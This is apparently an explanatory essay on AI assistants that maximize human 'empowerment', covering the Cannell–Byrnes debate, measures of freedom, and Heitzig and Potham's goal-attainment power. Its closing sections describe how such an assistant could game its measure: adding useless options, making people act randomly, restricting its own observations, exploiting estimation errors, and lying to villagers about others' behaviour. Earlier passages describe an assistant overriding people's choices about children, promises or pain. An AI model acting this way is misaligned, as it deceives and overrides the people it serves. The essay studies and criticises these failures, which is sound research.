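A couple deciding whether to have a child can still choose either future. Having the child permanently rules out some futures and makes many others harder to reach. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* mentions that a family with a child has far fewer choices about where to go on holiday, and warns that assistants should not get in the way of people having children. An assistant that maximized the couple's empowerment would protect their ability to have a child but discourage them from using it. When age was about to end that ability, the assistant would favour whichever choice left them more options.

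Cannell accepts that an AI serving a few people might try to stop them from reproducing, but he expects this tendency to weaken if the AI serves humanity as a whole. He also expects people to eventually live as minds running on computers, which wouldn't need to reproduce in the same way. But even an AI that served everyone would support a couple in having a child because of the effect on humanity's total empowerment, not because the couple wanted one.

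Parenthood is also a problem for Cannell's third premise. He says that almost all the values that depart from empowerment are related to sex, but Byrnes objects that this leaves out raising children. For many parents, raising a child is their most important long-term goal, and it takes about two decades, so a model of short-term wants wouldn't include it.

Promises are less clear-cut, because giving up one option can open others. If no court can make a borrower repay, nobody may be willing to lend to them. An assistant that looked far enough ahead would therefore help people sign binding contracts and keep a reputation for honesty. But suppose someone promises a dying friend to look after the friend's garden, and nobody else knows about the promise. Keeping it takes up every Saturday and opens no new options. The assistant has a reason to talk them out of it, even if keeping their word matters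 more to them than anything else they could do with the time.

Alice wanted to give up options for the sake of her health when she asked her assistant to refuse her future requests for unhealthy food. An assistant that maximized her empowerment over the next week would turn her down, because the arrangement would only remove choices during that week. An assistant that maximized it over 30 years might agree, because good health would give her more options later. Neither decision would depend on how much Alice wanted the arrangement.

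A person who wants to die is a hard case for this objective. JenniferRM, a commenter on Cannell's essay, asked how the AI would respond to someone who had spent 500 years climbing mountains and proving theorems and then decided they had lived long enough. Cannell answered that an AI serving only that person would never want them to give up, though by then the person might be powerful enough to ignore it.

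Cannell thinks an AI that maximizes human empowerment would prevent suicide, and he counts this in its favour because he thinks an ideal AI would do the same. In his example, Bob is happy until a cosmic ray causes a brain tumour that makes him suicidal. Before the tumour, Bob would have wanted the AI to prevent this, and afterwards he would probably accept a cure. Cannell thinks nearly everyone who wants to die would rather stop suffering and live, if they could.

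He is right about someone whose wish to die comes from a treatable illness, and an assistant that simply obeyed that person could do terrible harm. The argument is much weaker for a dying person whose suffering nobody can relieve, and several countries allow assisted dying in some such cases. Empowerment can't distinguish the two cases by whether the wish is settled or the illness treatable, because it measures only how many options the person would lose by dying.

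JenniferRM's objection also applies to smaller sacrifices. She argues that the proposal has already failed if people have to overpower the AI or bargain with it whenever they want to give up some options. Cannell replies that people would not need to bargain, because the AI would aim to give them more power. But it would also have a reason to withhold power that people were likely to use to reduce their later options.

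Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, similarly expect that a robot maximizing their own measure of human power would give people something they could use to harm themselves only if it predicted that they most probably wouldn't use it that way. They base this on informal reasoning, not proof or experiment.

### Fun and relief from suffering

Byrnes also disputes what Cannell concludes from evolution. Even if evolution gave people a taste for fun because fun tended to make them more capable, it doesn't follow that people want fun as a means to power. Fear of heights helps people stay alive and keep their options, but a frightened person on a cliff is thinking about the drop, not about preserving options. In a comment on Cannell's essay, Byrnes argues that people want to have fun and not to suffer as ends in themselves, so an AI that maximized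 empowerment would pursue different things for people than they want for themselves.

Suppose a person in constant pain can reach 64 outcomes. A drug would stop the pain but make them drowsy, leaving 48 outcomes. Taking it would reduce their empowerment by 0.42 bits, and empowerment doesn't measure the pain itself, so an assistant that maximized their empowerment would oppose the drug. The result changes if the pain also stops them from doing things, as severe pain often does. But then the assistant favors the drug because it makes them more capable, and would still leave them with any pain that didn't limit them.

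Cannell replies that most fun is closely tied to empowerment, since many video games are enjoyable because players gain new abilities. He therefore expects an empowering AI to preserve or even improve fun. Byrnes thinks Goodhart's law applies here, meaning that a measure tends to stop tracking what people care about once someone optimizes it hard. Fun and friendship may go together with power in ordinary life, but a capable AI would look for cases where they do not. In his example, a system of automated contracts might coordinate people better than trust does. An AI maximizing people's power might install that system and remove their feelings of trust and friendship, which would no longer be useful.

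Cannell doesn't think Goodhart's law applies in the usual way, because empowerment is by construction the measure that plans for nearly all goals converge on. This reply depends on the first premise in its strong form, which the power-seeking theorems don't establish. He gives a better answer in his notes to Byrnes, where he says the AI would also need a model of what people enjoy and a conservative idea of what counts as human, so that it doesn't change people too much. Those additions might well protect friendship. But the AI would then rely on a model of human values in exactly the cases where empowerment gives the wrong answer.

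### Counting options and measuring freedom

Economists and philosophers were arguing about whether to value options by counting them long before anyone proposed this for AI. In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (1990), Pattanaik and Xu asked when one set of options gives a person more freedom than another. They considered three axioms:

- Any two sets with only one option each give equal freedom, because neither offers a choice.
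- Two different options give more freedom than either one alone.
- Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which of them gives more freedom.

The only ranking that satisfies all three axioms is by number of options. Suppose one café serves only tea and another serves only coffee. By the first axiom, they give equal freedom. If both add juice, they still give equal freedom by the third axiom. Repeating such steps shows that all pairs are equal. By the second axiom, tea and coffee give more freedom than tea alone, and adding juice to both shows that three drinks give more freedom than two. The same reasoning works for sets of any size.

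When each action has only one possible result, channel-capacity empowerment ranks situations exactly as this rule does, so the objections to the rule also apply to this measure.

Pattanaik and Xu themselves had doubts about the third axiom, because it ignores how similar options are. Someone who can travel only by train and someone who can travel only in a blue car have equally little choice. If both are also offered a red car, the train and the red car seem to give more freedom than two cars that differ only in colour, but the axiom implies that both pairs give the same freedom. The thermostat with settings for every tenth of a degree raises the same problem for empowerment.

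Amartya Sen objected to measuring freedom by counting options, in *Welfare, Preference and Freedom* (1991) and elsewhere, because the quality of the options matters as well as their number. By the counting rule, three dreadful options give as much freedom as three wonderful ones. Both sets also give 1.58 bits of empowerment. Two wonderful options give only 1 bit, so an assistant could increase a person's empowerment by replacing them with three dreadful ones.

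One way to account for the quality of options is to ask what the person might come to want. In *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979), David Kreps studied people who choose a menu now and a dish later, without knowing what they will feel like eating. Such a person values a menu by its best dish for each taste they might have, weighted by how likely that taste is. Suppose they are equally likely to want fish or meat, getting what they want is worth 1, and getting anything else is worth 0. A menu with only fish is worth 0.5, and a menu with both is worth 1. Adding a bowl of gravel to either menu doesn't change its value, because the person will never want gravel. Turner, Smith and colleagues' measure of power has the same form, with reward functions in place of tastes. The result therefore depends on which tastes or reward functions one includes, and gravel would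 be a valuable option if the person were as likely to want it as fish.

In *On Preference and Freedom* (1998), Pattanaik and Xu later counted only the options that a reasonable person might choose from the set. This excludes gravel without requiring anyone to know what this diner wants, but someone still has to decide which preferences are reasonable.

Patrick Suppes proposed measuring freedom by entropy in *The Nature and Measurement of Freedom* (1996), so that people have more freedom when their choices are harder to predict. Three options that a person is equally likely to choose give 1.58 bits. If the person chooses one of them 98% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time, the figure is 0.16 bits. Rarely wanted options therefore add little, which partly answers Sen. But the measure shares a weakness with effective empowerment. A voter who always supports the same party would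 have almost no freedom under this measure, and would lose almost none if the government banned every other party.

There is no obvious way to rank sets of options well without considering what the options are worth to people. If we only count options, adding a plate of gravel to a menu improves it. If we measure the entropy of people's choices, someone with firm convictions is rated as unfree because their choices are predictable. The more plausible measures use at least a rough idea of what people could reasonably want.

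### Beginning without a goal and learning one

An assistant could start out ignorant of a person's goals and learn about them as it goes. Heitzig and Potham suggest this as a middle way between their own approach, which ignores people's actual goals, and assistance games. Their measure adds up how well a person could attain each of many possible goals, counting every goal equally. In the mixed version, the assistant weights each goal by how likely the person is to have it, and updates those weights as it observes the person. In simplified form, it maximizes

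Σ w(g) × C(g),

where C(g) is the person's chance of reaching goal g and w(g) is the current weight on that goal. If the weights never change, the assistant only empowers. If it learns fast and forgets nothing, it becomes an ordinary goal-inferring assistant. Designers could choose any speed in between.

At the fork, the assistant starts with a weight of ¼ on each of the four rooms and unlocks the right corridor, which leads to three of them. Suppose the person then does something that is four times as likely if they want the left room as if they want any other. The weight on the left room rises to 4/7, or 57%, and the assistant unlocks the left corridor instead. Any ratio above three to one would be enough to change its choice. Similarly, if a couple turned their study into a nursery, the assistant would have good reason to stop treating the chance to take a holiday as equal to the chance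 to have a child.

This seems a better division of labour than Cannell's, which uses empowerment for the long term and learned values for the short term. Parenthood differs from a vague wish to travel some day in how strong the evidence for it is, not in how far ahead it lies. Another commenter on Cannell's essay suggested switching between an empowering mode and a goal-inferring mode when a person seems ready to commit, but doubted that it would work well. Changing the weights gradually avoids a sudden switch, though the assistant still has to recognize a commitment. Byrnes suspects that if the learned part were good enough, empowerment would become unnecessary, because an AI that wanted people to flourish would give them power anyway. That may be true, but equal weights are still useful before the assistant has learned much.

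Giving goals unequal weights sacrifices neutrality. One of Heitzig and Potham's axioms requires that a person's power depend only on how well they can attain their possible goals, not on which goals those are. Someone who can reach any of eight goals for certain has 3 bits of power, whichever eight they are. With unequal weights, two people with the same abilities can get different scores because the assistant estimates their goals differently. The assistant may also let an option disappear because it predicts the person won't miss it. All the errors of goal inference can then return, including leaving the right goal off the list and treating a person's mistakes as preferences.

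If the assistant can influence what people want, it can also raise its score by steering them towards goals that are easy to reach, as the assistant in Carroll and colleagues' example did when it converted Bob to conspiracy theories. Slow learning and a minimum weight on every goal would limit this, but would also make the assistant less helpful with the goals people actually have.

A minimum weight would also protect people who have learned to want little. Sen has long argued that people who live with deprivation often adjust their desires to what seems possible. A woman whose family never let her go to school may no longer want to study. An assistant that considered only her present goals would have no reason to make schooling available to her, but it would have one if it also gave some weight to the goals she had given up.

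## Measuring power as the ability to reach many goals

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) proposed goal-attainment power as a replacement for channel-capacity empowerment. It is roughly the number of goals a person could reach if they tried, expressed in bits. The assistant doesn't need to know which of those goals the person has. In August 2026, Heitzig and Potham derived most of the measure from axioms.

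### What channel capacity leaves out

Channel capacity counts the futures a person can bring about, whether or not anyone could want them. Heitzig and Potham start instead from Amartya Sen's capability approach, which measures how well off people are by what they are able to do and be. For example, someone who owns a bicycle but can't ride it has the resource but not the capability to cycle. Sen was concerned with what people have reason to value, whereas Heitzig and Potham count any condition that a person might happen to want. They point out that a list of fundamental capabilities is hard to draw up, and that a machine would need to understand human life deeply to apply one.

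Capacity also measures power as if people made perfect use of their options. A panel of 1,000 unlabelled buttons, each with a different effect, counts as almost 10 bits, even for someone who doesn't know what any button does.

What people can achieve also depends on their beliefs about the machine and about each other. Salge and Polani's contrary robot does the opposite of what a person signals, so the person can send it anywhere if they know this, but will never get it to the right place if they expect it to obey. Drivers who expect everyone to keep right can get home safely only if robots keep right too. Heitzig and Potham therefore expect a robot that maximizes their measure to follow such norms, and a simple channel-capacity robot to ignore them, though they haven't analysed this formally.

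### From goals to capability

A goal, in this framework, is a set of states. "The kitchen is warm" is the set of all states with a warm kitchen, whatever else is true in them. The person's capability C(s, g) in state s for goal g is 1 if s already satisfies the goal, and 0 if everything has ended without satisfying it. In any other state,

C(s, g) = γ × E[C(s′, g)],

where s′ is the next state and γ is a discount slightly below 1. The average runs over what could happen next if the person were pursuing g. Working backwards from the states that satisfy the goal gives the chance of reaching it, reduced by a factor of γ for each step it takes. If γ is 0.99, a goal that the person will certainly reach in ten steps has a capability of 0.90. If they have only an even chance of reaching it then, the capability is 0.45.

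The axioms determine only part of this formula. One requires capability to be zero for exactly those goals the person has no chance of reaching. Another allows a capability of 1 only for goals already reached, which makes some discount necessary. Two more require that capability depend only on the capabilities in the possible next states, and that an outcome shared by two situations not affect which is better. These imply some kind of average, but they don't determine whether to transform the numbers before and after averaging. Heitzig and Potham call their choice of the simplest version pragmatic.

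The average also requires a model of how the person would behave if they had goal g. In the 2025 version, the person sometimes acts from habit. Otherwise they choose actions with probabilities proportional to exp(βQ), the rule that goal inference uses, where Q is how good they believe the action to be. In judging this, they consider what they expect other people to do and assume the worst of the robot, within whatever limits it has committed itself to. Heitzig and Potham make this assumption to give the robot a reason to commit itself, and they don't claim that people are this suspicious.

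The robot then works out the person's real chances, which can differ from what the person believes. Suppose someone wrongly thinks the library is shut on Sundays. Their capability to borrow a book on Sunday is low because they won't go. An assistant that told them the opening hours would raise their goal-attainment power. It wouldn't raise their channel capacity, because going to the library would already have worked.

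### From capability to power

The person's power in state s is

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ,

where the sum runs over all possible goals and the exponent ζ is greater than 1. Heitzig and Potham suggest an exponent of 2, which gives the following results.

| The person's situation | Sum of squared capabilities | Power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Can reach either of two goals for certain | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 bit |
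| Can reach either of two goals 90% of the time | 0.81 + 0.81 = 1.62 | 0.70 bits |
| Can reach only one goal, for certain | 1 | 0 |
| Can reach any of four goals half the time | 4 × 0.25 = 1 | 0 |
| Chance picks one of two results, whatever they do | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 | −1 bit |

The fourth row could describe someone who chooses between two coin tosses, one that decides between A and B and another that decides between C and D. Their channel capacity is 1 bit, since they control which toss takes place. Their goal-attainment power is zero, the same as if they could reach only one goal. (These examples count only the results of the choice. The 2026 version also requires the present state to satisfy some goal, so power can't fall below zero there.)

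The axioms lead to the formula in five steps.

1. Power depends on how attainable the goals are, not on which goals they are, and rises with each capability. A goal that is equally attainable in two situations can't affect which of them gives more power. These conditions imply a sum with one term for each goal.
2. Adding a goal that the person can't reach changes nothing, so an unreachable goal contributes zero.
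3. Moving some capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power. The terms must therefore rise faster than the capabilities themselves. With an exponent of 2, changing two chances from 60% and 40% to 70% and 30% raises the sum from 0.52 to 0.58.
4. If a delay reduces every capability by the same factor, the ranking of situations stays the same. Each term must then be the capability raised to a fixed exponent, and step 3 makes that exponent greater than 1.
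5. Power adds up across independent parts of life. If someone can choose freely among four jobs and eight homes, they have 32 combinations, and 2 bits plus 3 bits should make 5. This requires the logarithm.

Step 3 is the most open to dispute. Heitzig and Potham argue that someone choosing between two certain results has more power than someone choosing between two coin tosses, which seems right. But with an exponent of 2, raising a goal's chance from 90% to 100% adds 0.19 to the sum, while raising another's from zero to 10% adds only 0.01. An assistant would gain 19 times as much by perfecting what a person can nearly always do as by giving them a first chance at something new, though someone who has never been able to leave the house might value the first chance more.

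The main argument for an exponent of exactly 2 is symmetry. A person who can bring about any of k results at will has log₂ k bits of power, and a person has −log₂ k bits if chance picks among the same k results instead. In the earlier example of two disconnected lamps, the lamp that stays dark therefore gives a person 0 bits and the one that flickers gives them −1 bit. Both lamps have zero channel capacity, but a person who wants darkness can rely on the first.

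### How it compares with channel capacity

Heitzig and Potham prove that goal-attainment power is at least as large as channel capacity for a single choice if the exponent is 1, each possible result is one goal, and the person never makes mistakes. For example, the two buttons that each fail 10% of the time give 0.85 bits of power and 0.53 bits of capacity. If the person makes mistakes, power can fall below capacity.

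Conversely, the ability to reach different goals reliably guarantees a minimum capacity. Suppose a person can reliably reach whichever goal they choose, and no result satisfies two goals at once. Anyone who sees the result can then usually tell which goal the person had. The result can carry that information only because of the person's actions, so those actions must be able to transmit at least that much. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues express this argument as a formula. If someone can reach each of two goals 90% of the time, the formula gives a minimum capacity of 0.53 bits, which is exactly the capacity of the two buttons.

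But high capacity doesn't guarantee goal-attainment power. In one of their examples, a person has four possible goals and three time steps. A robot can either let them play with a board of seven switches, which blocks all four goals, or freeze the board and let them reach any one goal they like. With the board, they can flip one switch or none at each step, which makes 8³ = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. If the board is frozen, they can reach one of four goals at one of three moments, or none, which makes 13 histories, or 3.7 bits. A robot that maximizes capacity would choose the board, although the person could then reach none of their possible goals, while a robot that maximizes goal-attainment power would freeze the board, which gives the person 2 bits of that power.

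That result depends on the list of goals. If the designers also counted each setting of the switches as a goal, the person could reach 64 of them in three steps. The board would then give 6 bits, so the robot would choose it after all. Heitzig and Potham mention an alternative version of their measure that makes every state of the world model a goal, so that nobody has to draw up a list. In this example, that version would bring back the problem their measure was meant to solve.

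It is less clear how often the two measures disagree in ordinary situations. They ranked about 79% of pairs in the same order in Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' randomly generated situations, but those simulations made agreement more likely because every possible result was also a goal.

Goals that don't exclude one another cause a different problem. Suppose a passenger can't get off a train that passes through eight stations. If being at each station counts as a goal, the passenger will reach all eight, which gives them about 3 bits of goal-attainment power even though they have no control. The 2025 version avoids this by requiring goals that can't be reached one after another, such as being at a particular station at noon. The 2026 version drops that requirement, so anyone who uses it would need to choose goals with this problem in mind.

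### How many options to offer

An assistant that maximizes channel capacity would keep adding options for ever, because each new result raises log₂ k. Under Heitzig and Potham's measure there is a best number. Suppose a person chooses from a menu of k dishes, each of which satisfies a different goal. They pick the one they want with probability

e^β / (e^β + k − 1),

where a larger β means fewer mistakes. Each extra dish adds a goal but also gives the person one more way to choose wrongly. Power is highest when

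k ≈ (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1).

If β is 3 and the exponent is 2, the best menu has about 19 dishes.

| Dishes | Chance of getting the one they want | Goal-attainment power | Channel capacity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 95% | 0.86 bits | 1.00 bits |
| 5 | 83% | 1.80 | 2.32 |
| 10 | 69% | 2.25 | 3.32 |
| 19 | 53% | 2.40 | 4.25 |
| 50 | 29% | 2.08 | 5.64 |
| 100 | 17% | 1.51 | 6.64 |

With the best menu, the person gets the wrong dish almost half the time. Few diners would prefer it to a ten-dish menu, which gives nearly as much power with far fewer mistakes. An exponent of 3 would shorten the best menu to nine or ten dishes and raise the success rate to about 70%.

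The recommended number of dishes is also sensitive to β. Heitzig and Potham suggest that people typically make mistakes between 0.1% and 5% of the time, which puts β between about 3 and 7. The best menu could then have anywhere from 19 to about 1,000 dishes.

Psychologists have studied whether people do worse with more options. *On the advantages and disadvantages of choice* (Misuraca, Nixon and colleagues, 2024) describes a supermarket experiment in which 30% of shoppers who stopped at a table with 6 jams bought one, compared with 3% at a table with 24. But the paper's review of 49 articles finds that this *choice overload* occurs only under certain conditions. It is more likely when people are unsure what they want or the options are hard to compare. Experts can even find it harder to choose from a small selection. *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload* (Chernev, Bockenholt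 and Goodman, 2015) found a significant overall effect after accounting for such conditions, whereas earlier research had put the average effect near zero.

Having too few options also causes problems. In *Effects of Choice Set Sizes and Moderations of Anxiety and State Emotions*, people who could choose among 4 or 16 mental-health exercises were more satisfied with their decision than people offered only one, and appeared more likely to do an exercise.

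This research supports the idea that more options can leave people worse off, but it doesn't support this formula. The studies mostly measure whether people buy, postpone or regret a choice, not whether they pick the wrong thing by accident. The formula also treats every unwanted dish as an equally likely mistake, so adding ten soups to a menu would make it as hard to order a particular coffee as adding ten other coffees would. Misuraca and colleagues report that sorting a large selection into categories reduces overload, even if the categories are only called A and B. Heitzig and Potham allow β to vary with the situation, so an assistant could have a reason to organize the options instead of removing them.

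### Adding up power over time

An assistant also has to compare plans that give people power at different times and with different probabilities. For one person, the long-term measure is

L = −log₂ E[(Σ δᵗ 2^(−ηI(sₜ)))^ρ],

where the sum runs over future moments, δ is the assistant's discount and E averages over what might happen. (With several people, a further parameter, ξ, controls how strongly the measure protects the least powerful. The formula above sets it to 1.) If η is 1, a moment at 0 bits adds 1 to the sum before discounting, a moment at 1 bit adds ½ and a moment at 4 bits adds 1/16. The sum therefore measures how little power the person has over time, and the minus sign tells the assistant to keep it small.

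Suppose η and ρ are both 1. Two moments at 2 bits each add a total of 0.5 to the sum, while one moment at 0 bits and one at 4 bits add 1.06. The assistant prefers the smaller sum, so it favors steady power over uneven power with the same average. It avoids gambles for a similar reason. At a single moment, it values an even chance of 0 or 4 bits the same as a guaranteed 0.91 bits.

The axioms don't require this caution, since they allow three forms for combining power over time and three for combining it under uncertainty, including plain averages. Heitzig and Potham chose the forms that penalize uneven and uncertain power because they worry most about people losing power.

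That choice can make an assistant more protective than people would like. In the earlier example of the comfortable house, an assistant that maximizes average empowerment locks a person in once their risk of death passes one sixth, or about 17%. An assistant that maximizes L, with η and ρ at 1 and death counted as 0 bits, locks them in once the risk passes 1 in 63, or 1.6%. For the harsh cell, the threshold falls from 67% to 24%. Larger values of η or ρ lower both thresholds further.

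Every moment adds something to the sum, so if the world model stopped when a person died, their death would count as the end of their disempowerment. The designers therefore have to keep counting the person after death, with zero bits of power. Heitzig and Potham do this in an example about someone who may fall into a permanent coma.

The table shows what each parameter favours, with the values that Heitzig and Potham used in their 2025 simulation.

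| Parameter | A larger value favours | Value in simulation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| γ, the person's discount | Goals that take longer to reach | 0.99 |
| ζ, the exponent on capability | Reliable goals over many uncertain ones | 2 |
| ξ, aversion to inequality | The people with least power | 1 |
| δ, the assistant's discount | Power further in the future | 0.99 |
| η, aversion to uneven power over time | Steady power | 1.1 |
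| ρ, aversion to uncertainty | Plans with predictable results | 1 |
| β_r, how strictly the assistant maximizes | The highest-scoring action | 5 |

### A key, a door and a person waiting

The simulation used a small grid world with one robot and one simulated person. The person wanted to reach a green square but couldn't open the locked door in the way. The robot didn't know about the green square, and its list of possible goals included every open square on the grid.

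Training had two phases. In the first, a program learned how the person would try to reach each square. In the second, the robot learned by trial and error, and its reward depended on the person's power. Heitzig and Potham repeated the training five times with different random seeds. Each time, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step aside so that the person could pass. The robot got no separate reward for any of these steps, but opening the door put many more squares within the person's reach, which raised their power.

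This shows that an assistant can learn a useful sequence of actions from the measure, at least in a tiny world. It doesn't show that the new measure works better than channel capacity, which would also have risen when the door opened. Heitzig and Potham didn't compare the two, or test their robot against one that infers goals. The robot also had every possible goal on its list, whereas choosing the goals is one of the hardest parts of applying the measure elsewhere. Heitzig and Potham say tests in large environments with real people are still needed.

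### What the assistant has to be given

Computing the measure requires a world model, a model of human behaviour and a set of possible goals. Computing channel capacity already requires a world model. The other two requirements bring back some of the difficulties of goal inference, although the assistant no longer has to decide which goal a person has.

The behaviour model has to predict what a person would do to pursue goals they may never have had. Their past behaviour may be little help, and Armstrong and Mindermann's argument that a machine can't learn people's mistakes just by watching them applies here. Even a very simple model can be ambiguous. In Heitzig and Potham's example, a person can stay somewhere good or leave it permanently. For one value of β, the model allows three consistent predictions of how often they choose to stay (52%, 59% and 72%). A person who expects to leave by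 mistake later has less to gain from staying now, so expecting to stay less often can make them stay less often.

Heitzig and Potham hope to derive the goals from what language models have learned about the things people generally want. An assistant would then need no data about any particular person's goals. But someone would still have to decide how finely to divide the goals. If a list contains 100 goals about the colour of a wall and one about being able to walk, a person who can paint but not walk will appear to have far more power than one who can walk but not paint.

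Long lists of goals also create a practical difficulty, because the assistant has to work out how the person would pursue each one. This was feasible for the squares of a small grid but wouldn't be for every possible house in Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft task. Heitzig and Potham propose estimating the sum from a random sample of goals, but if a person can reach only a tiny fraction of the listed goals, most samples will contain none that the person can reach.

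## How an assistant could raise the measure without giving people control

An assistant that maximizes a number may raise it in ways its designers didn't intend. Researchers call this *reward hacking* when the number goes up but the thing it stands for does not. An experiment has shown one mild case of this with empowerment. The other possibilities either follow from the formulas or are dangers that researchers have pointed out but not observed.

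### Options that nobody needs

Suppose a person can choose among eight careers, which gives them 3 bits of channel-capacity empowerment. An assistant then installs 20 lamps, each with its own switch, which allow about a million combinations and add 20 bits. If the assistant closes off seven of the eight careers, the person still has 20 bits, far more than they started with. The measure adds up the bits from independent choices, whatever the choices concern. Going from eight careers to 16 would add 1 bit, the same as adding one more lamp, which is much easier to provide.

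This problem follows from the definition alone, and no assistant in the experiments described so far did anything like it. Effective empowerment is less vulnerable to this problem because switches that nobody touches don't increase it.

For goal-attainment power, the result depends on the list of goals. Suppose the list contains the eight careers and, for each lamp, the goals of having it on and having it off. Without switches, the person can reach all eight careers, and each lamp satisfies one of its two goals because it is always either on or off. That makes 28 goals, or 4.8 bits. With switches, they can reach all 48, or 5.6 bits. Losing the switches would lower the measure by 0.8 bits, while losing seven of the eight careers would lower it by only 0.2. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that such lopsided lists leave room for manipulation.

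### Making people harder to predict

The limit behind the code assistant's rule also gives an assistant a reason to make people less predictable. For a person's action A and a later state S,

I(A; S) = H(A) − H(A | S) ≤ H(A).

If a person's effective empowerment is already close to the entropy of their actions, H(A), an assistant can raise it further only by making their behaviour more random.

A commuter can catch any of four trains to work, one of which is much faster. They know the timetable and always take the fast train, so their effective empowerment over which train they catch is zero. If an assistant hides the timetable and the commuter starts choosing at random, their effective empowerment rises to 2 bits, and they arrive late three days out of four. Their channel capacity is 2 bits in both cases. Their goal-attainment power falls if being at work on time is one of the listed goals.

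This route also follows from the formula, and most experiments would not have revealed it. Yang and colleagues, for example, give their simulated people fixed rules of behaviour to isolate the effect of the assistant's learning, but real people change their habits in response to a machine. Even a fixed rule can produce more random behaviour in some situations than in others, so an assistant could learn to create those situations.

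The code assistant in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* had no such opportunity, because it learned from finished programs and its suggestions could not change what the programmer had written. Training on fixed records has limits, but it removes this incentive.

### Looking away

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* warns that a future assistant able to restrict its own observations might hack its reward. The paper's experiments did not show this happening.

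Such an assistant can raise the score by seeing less of the present. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and a person takes an umbrella exactly when the morning sky is dark. An assistant that watches the sky can already predict both the umbrella and the wet street, so the person's action adds no information and the score is zero. If the assistant points its camera away from the sky, the umbrella perfectly predicts whether the street will be wet, and the score rises to 1 bit even though the person doesn't control the weather. Seeing less of the future wouldn't help, because the person gets no credit for opening a door if the assistant can't tell whether it's open.

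An assistant that estimates effective empowerment from records can't distinguish what people cause from what they respond to unless it also observes what they were responding to. Channel capacity avoids this problem if the assistant calculates it from a correct model of what each action causes. Records may show that streets are usually wet when people carry umbrellas, but a correct model would show that carrying one on a clear day leaves the street dry.

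### Errors in the stand-in

The failure that did occur involved a rough substitute for empowerment. Du and colleagues reran their block-moving task using the variance of sampled end states instead of the number of distinct ones.

| Set-up | Count of end states: success | Mean steps | Variance: success | Mean steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person in corner | 100% | 5.24 | 99% | 8.79 |
| Person in centre | 100% | 4.80 | 100% | 6.71 |

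They explain that the inaccurate measure occasionally led the assistant to block the goal. One failure in 100 trials is thin evidence, but the person also needed more steps in both set-ups, so the substitute clearly made the help worse. Nothing suggests that the assistant had found a systematic way to exploit the error. (The copilot that hovered instead of landing is a different kind of failure, since landing really does reduce a pilot's options.)

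A more capable assistant could exploit gusts of wind, which raise the variance. Suppose that in calm air a lander's controls produce a variance of 4 and noise adds 1. In a storm, the controls produce only 2 and noise adds 10. The total variance rises from 5 to 12, so an assistant that maximizes variance would steer into the storm. The pilot's empowerment would fall from 1.16 bits to 0.13, according to the signal-and-noise formula for smoothly moving systems.

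Errors in learned estimates can also raise the measure. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* uses two networks, one given the person's action and one not, and credits the person whenever the second predicts an outcome less accurately, even if it is only poorly trained. Suppose an automatic door always opens at noon. The correct reward is zero, because the person has no effect on the door. But if the network without the action gives the door a 50% chance of opening and the network with the action gives it 100%, the reward is 1 bit. The assistant would then have a reason to spend time wherever the network without the action is poorly trained.

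### Models that flatter the score

Heitzig and Potham worry about "convenient" models that are inaccurate in ways that make people look powerful. The faults could lie in the world model, in how finely it divides up the world, in the set of goals or in the model of human behaviour. They worry most about the behaviour model, and their 2025 paper lists the parts of it at risk: how often people act from habit, what those habits are, how reliably people choose well and what they expect of each other. They have not observed this failure.

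The menu of 100 dishes shows how large the effect could be. A diner with a β of 3 gets the dish they want 17% of the time and has 1.5 bits of goal-attainment power. If the assistant assumes a β of 7, it expects them to get it 92% of the time and estimates their power at 6.4 bits. It would keep adding dishes even though the diner already usually fails to get the one they want.

Estimation errors can inflate all three measures even if nobody tampers with the assistant's model. Suppose 100 actions would each leave a person with 3 bits, and the assistant's estimates contain random, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1 bit. The highest estimate will average 5.5 bits. An assistant that always picks the highest estimate therefore tends to pick actions it has overestimated, and the overestimate grows with the number of actions it can consider.

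Some wrong predictions are also self-fulfilling. If the model predicts that a person will never use the workshop, the assistant may leave it locked, and the person's behaviour will then match the prediction. Heitzig and Potham suggest that querying the model about hypothetical cases might help. These could include what the person would do if the workshop were open.

### Useful falsehoods

An assistant with an accurate model can still have a reason to mislead people. Goal-attainment power depends on what people expect of each other, so Heitzig and Potham suspect that their robot might give people false beliefs about each other when true ones would make their goals harder to reach. They expect this mainly in dilemmas where people who act on accurate expectations fail to reach the result that is best for everyone. Their reasoning is informal, and they don't support it with a proof or a simulation.

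Suppose a lake stays stocked only if at least six in ten villagers limit their catch. Six in ten are willing, but only while they think nearly everyone else does the same. If they learn the true figure, they stop, and the fish disappear. An assistant that falsely tells them nearly everyone limits their catch keeps the lake stocked, so goals that require fish remain achievable.

Channel capacity at a single moment doesn't depend on what people believe. But an assistant that plans ahead to maximize it would have the same reason to lie, because an empty lake would leave people with fewer options next year.

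Heitzig and Potham are unsure whether to call this behaviour undesirable, because it occurs only when it increases people's power overall. The villagers keep their fish, but some of them would have chosen differently if they had known the facts. The measure doesn't count that loss unless making an informed choice is itself on the list of goals. It would be strange to say people control a lake when their policy for it depends on a machine deceiving them.

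### When a measure leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives an early mathematical model of such failures. In the model, people care about several features of the world, but the machine's objective includes only some of them, and all the features compete for limited resources. If the optimization converges, every omitted feature ends at its lowest possible level, because any resources still devoted to it could have been used to raise the score.

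One example is a system that recommends content. People care equally about its advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community, and the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The best mix has 5 of each, a total of 20. If no amount can fall below zero, a system that maximizes only revenue and quality ends with 7.07 of each and nothing of the other two, a total of 14.1. The total rises at first and then falls, so early results can look encouraging.

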